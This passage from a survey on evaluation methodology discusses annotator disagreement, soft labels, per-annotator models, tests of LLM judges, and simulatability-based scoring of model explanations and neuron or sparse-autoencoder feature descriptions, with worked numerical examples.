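One reply is to keep the idea of a single truth but drop the assumption that judges err independently. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted a model that allows pairs of judges to err together, using six language models as the judges. Compared with a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.90 for judging whether a passage answers a question, from 0.61 to 0.68 for spotting false summaries, and from 0.72 to 0.79 for identifying toxic comments. The toxicity result is the hardest to interpret because the reference was whether at least half of the human annotators had called a comment toxic, so matching it more closely would also mean reproducing any misconception they shared.

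Researchers can also look for evidence of shared errors. With four or more observers, the data provide more counts than the model needs to estimate its parameters, so a poor fit may show that errors are not independent. Walter and Irwig caution that this check can easily miss a problem. It would miss a misconception held by every annotator, because that produces no disagreement to analyse.

A more direct remedy is to recruit annotators who are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons. If similar training produces similar mistakes, a panel should include people with different training. In the example above, two more annotators who shared C's understanding of friendly swearing would have reversed the majority. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* applies the same logic to laboratory tests for a disease of sheep and goats. It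 treats two antibody tests as dependent because they measure the same biological process, but treats both as independent of tests that look for the bacterium itself.

Outside checks, such as biopsies for labels on medical scans, are stronger still. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify comments in software code. Dawid and Skene's method needs more than two labellers to work unaided, so the study set the starting estimates from 400 human labels. Any errors in those labels would affect the estimates, whereas a biopsy does not depend on anyone's reading of the scan. But biopsies cover a skewed sample, because doctors take tissue mainly when they already suspect cancer, as *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out. The results therefore reveal few of the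 cancers that everyone overlooked.

For some labels, it is unclear what an outside check would be. In Passonneau and Carpenter's data, trained annotators often took the verb "meet" to mean filling a want or need where most crowdworkers took it to mean satisfying a condition. When the editors of the next version of the dictionary dropped the crowdworkers' sense, they changed the list of possible answers without discovering any fact about those sentences that the crowdworkers had missed.

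Chew and colleagues propose a test for whether a task has one truth to recover. Annotators judge whether each other's labels are acceptable, and a statistical model separates the effects of items, people and pairs of people. If rejections cluster on certain items, regardless of who labelled them, the annotators seem to be trying to measure the same thing. If particular people or pairs consistently accept or reject each other's labels, the annotators may be applying different standards, in which case correcting the minority would remove opinions instead of errors.

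## The view that disagreement belongs in the reference

A third view is that the reference should record how annotators' answers were divided. When annotators apply different standards, a single label hides that difference, which a developer may need to know about. This view suits questions about people's judgments, such as whether readers find the forum reply rude, better than questions a biopsy could settle.

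### Why people can differ without anyone being wrong

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against giving every item a single correct label. In Plank's example, a friend answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent." Two careful annotators could reasonably differ on whether that means yes or no. Plank calls such differences "human label variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. A single label still makes sense where people largely agree, as they do about whether a photo shows a bird.

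A model trained on a dataset that stores only the majority answer learns to give only that answer, and then scores well for doing so when tested against the same labels. The score doesn't measure whether the model could have recognised the other reading. Discarding contested items doesn't solve this, because it wastes data and, as Plank notes, can make models worse.

Collecting more labels does not eliminate disagreement among annotators. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier projects on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One team collected 50 labels for each of nearly 500 sentence pairs and concluded that it could not dismiss the disagreement as noise. Another collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and people still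 disagreed on most of them. But more labels alone can't show that the minority has good reasons, because large crowds also include careless people.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, take the more radical position that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement. That is hard to accept for a question such as whether a lump is cancerous, which a biopsy can test. But their practical proposal, "crowd truth", does not depend on it. They propose having many people annotate the same sentence and using the spread of their answers to represent the range of reasonable interpretations. According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), ordinary datasets miss this range because they have too few annotators or because a majority vote removes it afterwards.

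In 2023 Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile called for a "perspectivist turn" in how researchers build reference labels. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the information in disagreement by modelling each annotator's labels instead of merging them. But Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, argue that the usual idea of ground truth still treats disagreement as technical noise.

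### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep disagreement is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If six of ten annotators call the forum reply rude, its soft label is 0.6 rude and 0.4 not rude. Developers can then use cross-entropy to score a model that gives "rude" a probability of p:

−[0.6 × ln(p) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. Suppose one model predicts 0.60 and another predicts 0.99.

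| Predicted probability of "rude" | Matches the majority? | Cross-entropy against the majority label | Cross-entropy against the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | yes | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | yes | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Both models are equally accurate, because both favour the majority answer. The more confident model has the better cross-entropy against the majority label but a much worse one against the soft label, because it gives only a 1% chance to an answer that four in ten people gave. Even a model that predicted 0.50 for every comment would do better against the soft label, with a cross-entropy of 0.69.

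Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used both kinds of reference in one test. Annotators answered five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed. They mostly agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned the German state of Saxony, so the researchers scored models against the majority answer on these two questions. The annotators agreed much less on whether a post was intolerant and on two questions about entertainment. For these three, the researchers compared how often a model gave each answer over five runs with the share of annotators who gave it. Among three versions of the model Qwen 2.5 VL, the middle-sized one did worst on both majority-scored questions but came closest to the annotators' split on intolerance. The largest came closest on the two entertainment questions. A developer who looked only at the majority-scored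 questions would have missed the middle-sized model's advantage on intolerance.

Like a majority vote, a soft label from five annotators is only a rough estimate. If readers in general split 60 to 40, all five annotators will still agree about 9% of the time. A soft label also doesn't settle whether a moderator should remove the comment, because someone still has to decide how many offended readers are too many.

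### Models of individual annotators

A soft label of 0.6 doesn't show whether the same people dissent on every comment that contains swearing. A model of individual annotators keeps that information by predicting each person's label separately. Sarumi and colleagues use a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers. They add a second list, which the system learns for each annotator, and a third based on the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. A classifier uses all three to predict which labels that person would choose. For each item, training skips the annotators who didn't label it, so not everyone has to label everything.

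Developers can combine these predictions to suit the question. A forum whose members swear among friends could give more weight to annotators who tolerate swearing. Someone has to choose the weights, and the same is true when people disagree about which chatbot answer they prefer.

Such a model is useful only if annotators have stable habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such habits in the VariErr NLI data, the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed. The four annotators had also explained their labels, and the researchers trained classifiers to identify the annotator from a label and its explanation. The classifiers were right 57% of the time from a single example, against 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples. The annotators clearly differed in consistent ways, but these may include writing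 habits, such as the length of their explanations, and carelessness, as well as differences in judgement.

### Separating error from variation

Some disagreement is just carelessness. An annotator misreads a sentence, forgets the instructions or clicks the wrong button, and a soft label gives that mistake the same weight as a considered view.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr to separate annotation errors from genuine disagreement. In the first round, four annotators gave each sentence pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still endorsed their own explanation.

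According to the first sentence of one pair, newspaper preprints can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. According to the second, they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the text gives no upper limit. A third answered "implied" but later rejected their own explanation, as did everyone else. The fourth answered "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. This annotator also later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. Both "implied" and "contradiction" count as errors because the annotators who chose them rejected their own explanations. If the researchers had relied on the other annotators' approval instead, "contradiction" would not have counted as an error.

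The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (15%) were errors by the researchers' rule. Removing these errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a chance-corrected scale, but the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each. Carelessness therefore explains some of the disagreement, but far from all of it. The error rate may not apply to other datasets, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

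A label that few people choose can still be correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious in several ways and counted the errors among the top 100. A random ranking would put about 15 errors there. There were 35 when labels were ranked by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, and 47 when they were ranked by the verdicts of the other VariErr annotators, who had read the explanations. OpenAI's GPT-4, which also read the explanations, got 46, though it did clearly worse than the annotators over the whole ranking.

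The rule can fail because annotators may stand by a misreading, or abandon a defensible view after reading a colleague's better explanation. It also depends on their willingness to admit mistakes. Chew and colleagues found that some annotators were much readier than others to reject their own earlier explanations. On a log-odds scale, differences between annotators had a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.05 for differences between sentence pairs.

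On the same data, Chew and colleagues' test for a single truth found these sources of variation in whether people accepted each other's labels.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The person judging the label | 1.16 |
| The sentence pair | 0.94 |
| The particular combination of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| The person who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that separate truths describe the data better than one shared truth, but the figures look more mixed. By their own criterion, separate truths should make differences between labellers and between combinations of people much larger than differences between items, and here they are much smaller. The largest figure shows that some judges were stricter than others. That could reflect different standards, but with only four judges, one unusually strict person could account for much of it. They also caution that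 two people may accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

### When more information does not settle the matter

If people disagree because a sentence leaves something out, more information should reduce the disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with photo captions. Five people judged whether a caption implied or contradicted a statement, and the same five later judged the statement against the photo. Across 225 statements, disagreement fell for 63 and rose for 85, with no clear change on average.

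The photos gave annotators new things to interpret. One caption mentioned only a man, a gun and a dog, and all five annotators agreed that it did not settle whether a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photo, two still thought the question was unsettled. Two others said the man was shooting, not posing, and the fifth thought he was hunting and accepted the statement.

Annotators also disagreed over whether a dog playing with a football was happy. Two thought it was, three thought nobody could tell, and seeing the photo changed no one's label. It is hard to say what further fact would settle this. Another statement described two snarling dogs as pitbulls, and annotators disagreed about the breed. Some of them were probably wrong about the breed, which is a matter of fact. The same dataset therefore contains some disagreements that call for a soft label and others that a dog expert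 should resolve.

Few annotators seem to have been guessing, though they could still have been wrong. Their average confidence was about 4.7 out of 6 when they split three to two, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed.

The photos and statements came from e-SNLI-VE, an existing dataset with one label per item, and the researchers chose 75 items with each label. The new majority kept 83% of the "contradiction" labels, 69% of the "entailment" (implied) labels and 71% of the "neutral" ones. Labels rarely switched between entailment and contradiction. The new annotators did not reproduce the old label for 58 of the 225 items, about a quarter. Some of those old labels may still be right, since five new annotators can be wrong too. The rate of mismatch is probably lower for the whole dataset, because every chosen item had originally been neutral when paired with its caption, and earlier research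 had found such items especially sensitive to the switch from caption to photo.

### What re-asking annotators would show

None of these researchers asked the same person to label exactly the same item again from scratch. VariErr's annotators judged explanations that had already been written, and Riedler and colleagues' annotators saw a photo only the second time. Chew and colleagues' model includes a term for momentary lapses, but its two "trials" are two ways of scoring a single label, so they cannot measure how often someone would change their mind.

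Suppose ten people split six to four on whether a comment is rude. Six of them might always call it rude and four never, or all ten might be unsure and each say "rude" 60% of the time. The soft label, which records the share of "rude" answers, is 0.6 either way. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could ask everyone again a month later without showing them their earlier answers. All ten will repeat their answers if their views are fixed, but if they are all unsure, each has a 52% chance of giving the same answer twice (0.6² + 0.4²).

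The result would help a developer choose a method. If annotators hold fixed views, that is a reason to model them individually, whereas a soft label loses little information if they all waver in the same way. But stable answers are reliable and may still not be valid, and people who remember an item may repeat their old answer without thinking.

### Differences over reasons

People can agree on a label and still highlight different words to justify it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited annotators in six groups, combining two age bands with three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and White). The final data came from 744 people, who each labelled about ten items and highlighted the words that supported their choice. The items were customer reviews, film reviews and commonsense questions. Each item went to one annotator from each group.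 They compared highlights only for the 522 items on which all six groups had chosen the same label, so that disagreement over labels would not affect the comparison.

White annotators' highlights were on average more similar to other people's than young Black annotators' highlights were, and the latter differed most on the reviews. The researchers then used two explanation methods to estimate which words most influenced 16 models, and compared those words with each group's highlights. The models were BERT and similar ones, which are tiny by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

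On both sets of reviews, the models' words generally matched older annotators' highlights better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity. The exception was film reviews, where they matched young White annotators' highlights better than those of older White annotators. On the commonsense questions, the groups hardly differed. With one of the explanation methods, the average F1 score was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's highlights well.

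Larger models generally predicted the labels better, but their highlights tended to match people's less. With an attention-based explanation method, agreement fell as model size increased on all three datasets. With a method that traces the output back through the network, the fall was statistically significant only for customer reviews, and agreement rose on the commonsense questions. The gaps between groups did not shrink in larger models.

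Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had only one person from each group annotate each item, so individual differences add noise to the comparison between groups. They also excluded people whose stated ethnicity did not match the recruitment records, many of them Latino. The scores measure plausibility, so they cannot show whose highlights came closest to what the models did. Still, a model's score depended partly on whose reasons served as the reference. A developer could show this by recording the share of annotators who marked each word, which amounts to a soft label for rationales.

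### Checking an LLM judge when several ratings are acceptable

Developers usually check an LLM judge against people's ratings, which creates the same problem. If six raters call a chatbot's answer helpful and four call it unhelpful, a judge that calls it unhelpful counts as wrong, even if most of the six would have accepted that rating.

Guerdan and colleagues, who call this problem "rating indeterminacy", recommend asking people for every rating they consider reasonable. Suppose ten raters, each choosing one rating, split six to four in favour of "helpful" on both answer A and answer B. If they could give every rating they found acceptable, eight would include "unhelpful" for A, but only the original four would for B. A judge's rating of "unhelpful" would therefore be reasonable for A but doubtful for B. The developer couldn't see this difference if each rater had to pick a single option.

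Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test to check whether a judge could take a person's place:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. Measure how well that person agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the judge agrees with them.
3. Count a win for the judge if a statistical test shows that it does about as well or better, with an allowance for the higher cost of human work.
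4. Repeat this for every annotator. The judge passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

The test favours typical opinions, although it doesn't require a judge to match the majority on every item, since people don't do so either. If ten annotators split six to four, a judge that always sides with the majority ties with or beats all ten without ever giving the minority's rating. When the researcher sets aside one of the six, the judge and the absent annotator each agree with five of the remaining nine people. When one of the four is set aside, the judge agrees with six of the remaining nine and the absent annotator with only three. A developer who wants a judge to reflect the split has to collect several ratings from it for each item and compare their spread with the soft label.

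## The view that a correct explanation lets someone predict the model

On a fourth view, an explanation is correct to the extent that it lets someone predict the model's outputs better than they could without it. This standard is called simulatability, and its reference is the model's own behaviour.

In the forum example, a reader who sees "Brilliant" highlighted might expect the classifier to accept the reply if it began "Good question" instead. If the classifier calls that version rude too, the highlight has misled the reader. This test needs no human labels, because anyone can check the prediction by running the classifier.

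Simulatability, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but nobody could use them to predict much. Simulatability is therefore a good standard for a developer who wants users to know what to expect from a model, but less suitable for a researcher who wants to know what happens inside one.

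### Predicting the same input or an edited one

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two tests of whether an explanation lets someone predict a model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, simplified the second test. They edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale.

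Forward simulation is trivial if the person predicts the model's output for the same input that the explanation covers. LIME, for example, shows the model's predicted probability alongside the highlighted words, so a reader can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore had participants study explanations of 16 examples and then predict the outputs for other inputs. For the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that the output changed half the time, so copying the original output would be no better than guessing at random.

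One classifier classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An edited version of the review began "Mostly just bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had identified as the main positive words. That suggested the output would stay positive, and it did. Three of the participants' six predictions were right before they saw an explanation from LIME or one other method, and five of six were right afterwards.

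In another case, the classifier labeled a film review containing "bittersweet" as positive, but labeled it negative after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes. One method's explanation was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are likely to be positive. Even if that is true, a reader can't use it to predict the label when the word is missing. Participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right after seeing explanations.

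### What people could have guessed anyway

People can often predict a model's outputs without an explanation. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the right answers can predict 90% of its outputs while knowing nothing about how it works. A test of an explanation therefore needs a control in which people make the same predictions without it.

Hase and Bansal had each participant predict the same items before and after seeing explanations. They also chose items so that the classifier was wrong on half, which meant someone who always gave the right label would score only 50%. Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who made 2,166 predictions about two small neural networks. One classified film reviews, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000.

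Without explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the census records. Of the five explanation methods, only two produced statistically significant improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, and a method that showed a similar past example raised accuracy on edited inputs by nearly 10 points. These two results are tentative, because the researchers made 20 such comparisons and would expect about one to look significant by chance. The margins of error were mostly around 10 points, so the study could also have missed useful effects.

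Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not detectably predict whether an explanation had helped. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This is a further reason not to treat satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that it is correct.

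### Explanations that leak the answer

Explanations in words often reveal the output. For example, a reader told that "the reply mocks the person who asked" can predict the label "rude" without learning anything useful about how the classifier would label other replies.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured this leakage by training a language model to predict outputs and then giving it the explanation without the input. If it predicted the output correctly, they counted the explanation as leaking. By this measure, about 85% of human explanations for a set of commonsense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97% of those in e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Leakage makes the raw prediction accuracy hard to interpret, though they do not regard it as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often includes its conclusion.

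Their remedy is to calculate the gain in accuracy over the control separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then average the two:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The average gain is 29 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 20. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that this correction can still fail when leakage is very frequent. At a leakage rate of 97%, the three explanations in every hundred that don't leak would determine half the score.

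Edited inputs reduce the problem, because an explanation of the original output doesn't state the new one.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible, but it would have led a reader to expect it to answer yes.

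In one test, language models write follow-up questions, and people judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies an answer to whether pigs can use chopsticks, but "omnivores can eat meat" does not. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. A second measure, generality, is higher when the explanation implies answers to more varied questions.

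GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes/no questions of general knowledge. The measure can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the explanations' plausibility (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between raters).

However, the precision measurement has no control condition in which readers predict the model's answers without seeing the explanation. Precision averaged about 80% across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were about equally hard, a reader who ignored the explanations and always predicted the right answer might have done nearly as well.

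*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the control and reports the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 0.30. The score accounts for explanations having less room to help when a model is already easy to predict.

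The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from the same datasets and mostly differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider would not have.

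Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

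Two other studies, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), compare predictions before and after the explanation in the same way. In the second, both people and language models make the predictions.

### When a language model takes the reader's place

Experiments with people are expensive, so language models now often make the predictions. But a capable language model may do the classifier's task itself and make little use of the explanation.

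In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, using a balanced set on which half of the classifiers' outputs were wrong. Always predicting the correct label would score 0.5. With only the task and the names of the possible labels, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors there without any information about the classifiers, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

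Adding explanations changed few predictions. In a task that involved sorting biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method associated dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as words that counted against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most on an emotions dataset with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors were less able to rely on their own answers.

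When label names are hidden, an explanation can score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced "surgeon" and the other names with codes, then added a dummy explanation that only revealed the name behind each code. It outscored every real method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden labels, and using more items that the classifier got wrong.

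*ALMANACS* (2023) uses test inputs that differ systematically from the examples a predictor has already seen. If the inputs were similar, the predictor could interpolate between the examples without understanding the model. This makes the benchmark a harder test of whether an explanation captures a rule that the model follows, though two different rules could still lead to the same predictions on all the inputs tested.

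### Predicting activations from a description

Researchers use the same idea to test descriptions of what happens inside a model. The thing to predict is then the activation of a neuron (a single unit in the network) or a feature. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a method now known as simulation scoring:

1. A language model sees passages of text along with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
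2. A language model sees the description and the text of test passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose the description is "words about dogs" and the test passage is "The puppy barked twice". The neuron in fact responds only to "barked".

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation | Real minus mean | Predicted minus mean | Product |
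|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| puppy | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| barked | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| twice | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Both means are 2. The products of the differences from the mean add up to 32, and the squared differences add up to 48 for the real values and 24 for the predicted ones. The correlation is 32 ÷ √(48 × 24), or 0.94. If the predictions for "puppy" and "barked" were swapped, the correlation would be 0. Halving every prediction would leave it at 0.94, because correlation measures the pattern of activations and not their size.

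OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description may fail on unfamiliar text, because it describes only a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

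Simulation takes a lot of compute for sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of features. It also tends to use passages where the feature is active, which can give descriptions that are too broad high scores. If a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" will score well unless the test includes other uses of the word.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed simpler yes/no tests. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model decides whether they fit the description. For a feature described as "American football positions, specifically the tight end position", a passage about a Patriots tight end should get a "yes" in detection,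 and also in fuzzing if "tight end" is marked. A passage about line coaches with "about" marked should get a "no" in fuzzing.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A description that identifies the right tokens but leaves out the context they need can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 70B, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing costs $676, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text that activated the features. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

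Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active examples and the accuracy on inactive ones, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note that these tests penalise descriptions that are too narrow but can give high scores to slightly broad ones. They replaced free text with a compact notation for words, categories and contexts. Descriptions in this notation scored about as well as ordinary ones and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one common method.

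### High scores without the description

Most features are rarely active, so testers can't just draw passages at random. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing no active tokens, in which case testers couldn't use it to check whether the description identifies them. Testers therefore look for active examples and mix them with inactive ones. If they prepare the two kinds differently, a scorer may be able to tell them apart without using the description.

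In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) found such differences in fuzzing tests stored by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of model features. The sample was 1,001 tests of 500 randomly chosen features from GPT-2 small. The active examples were 17-token passages cut around the feature's strongest activation, which fell on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The marks therefore nearly always included the middle token in active examples and almost never did in inactive ones. The rule "answer yes if the middle token has a mark" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

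Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If that inference is wrong and the marks in inactive examples were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the language models. A second rule avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks, which averaged 3.6 in inactive examples and 1.9 in active ones. It scored 0.969. Chen also found that the current version of delphi, open-source software for running these tests, always marks the same position in inactive examples. A rule based on that position scored 0.978.

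The language models may not have used these clues. On a subset of 50 features, each of three scorers correctly accepted 9 or 10 of its 11 active examples with no mark on the middle token and rejected all five inactive examples with a mark there. These are too few cases to be sure, and the scorers might still have used the number of marks.

OpenAI's simulation data have a similar weakness. The file for each neuron lists the five passages with the strongest activations first. Across 400 neurons, predicting constant activity in those five passages and none in the others gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen devised this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 can't have used it because it did not see the order. But the rule shows that a correlation of 0.227 is possible without knowing anything about which words activate a neuron.

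Chen proposes several repairs:

- Cut passages at random positions, so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere.
- Give inactive examples the same pattern of marks as active ones. Chen proved that any rule based only on the marks would then have an expected score of 0.5, but did not build such a test.
- For simulation, report how well the predictions distinguish tokens within a passage, separately from how well they distinguish one passage from another.
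- Report the best score that a rule can get without the description, and the score when the descriptions are shuffled among features.

Cutting the passages at random positions made a token's position almost useless as a clue. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model whose maker has not disclosed its training data, on these passages. Its average correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An openly available Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were evidently using the descriptions.

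Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's original passages (0.478) than on the new ones, but it ranked the features in a similar order on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.73). So the original passages may inflate scores without greatly changing which descriptions look best. The comparison is imperfect because the new passages were also longer and included a larger share of inactive examples.

### How much the procedure affects the score

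Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with the features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, after changing one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and they treated values below 0.5 as poor. A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the procedure changes. Small negative values are possible because these are estimates.

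| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The first figure in each pair is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Simulation and detection were fairly robust to rewording the description, as they should be if the scorer responds to its meaning, but fuzzing was not. All three were unreliable when the researchers drew a different random set of passages from the same source.

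A change in the source of the text is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in code than in encyclopedia articles. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of text, where this explanation is less convincing.

Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The researchers compared only three types, and a more varied set might account for more of the variation. Still, if two papers used different passages, a modest difference between their scores is weak evidence that one autoencoder is easier to interpret.

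Average scores can hide this instability. Across four sources of text, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 while individual features changed rank. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features from one random set of passages overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as by chance, or less. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring features for closer study may therefore be choosing largely by luck.

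## The view that a correct explanation survives intervention

On the last of the five views, an explanation is a claim about causes, so it is correct only if changing what it names changes the output in the way it implies. If "Did you" made the classifier label the forum reply rude, removing those words should greatly reduce the classifier's confidence in that label. A description that predicts exactly when a feature is active may not meet this standard, because it doesn't show whether the feature affects the output.

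The experimenter has to decide what to change and what to put in its place, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

### Information a model encodes and information it uses

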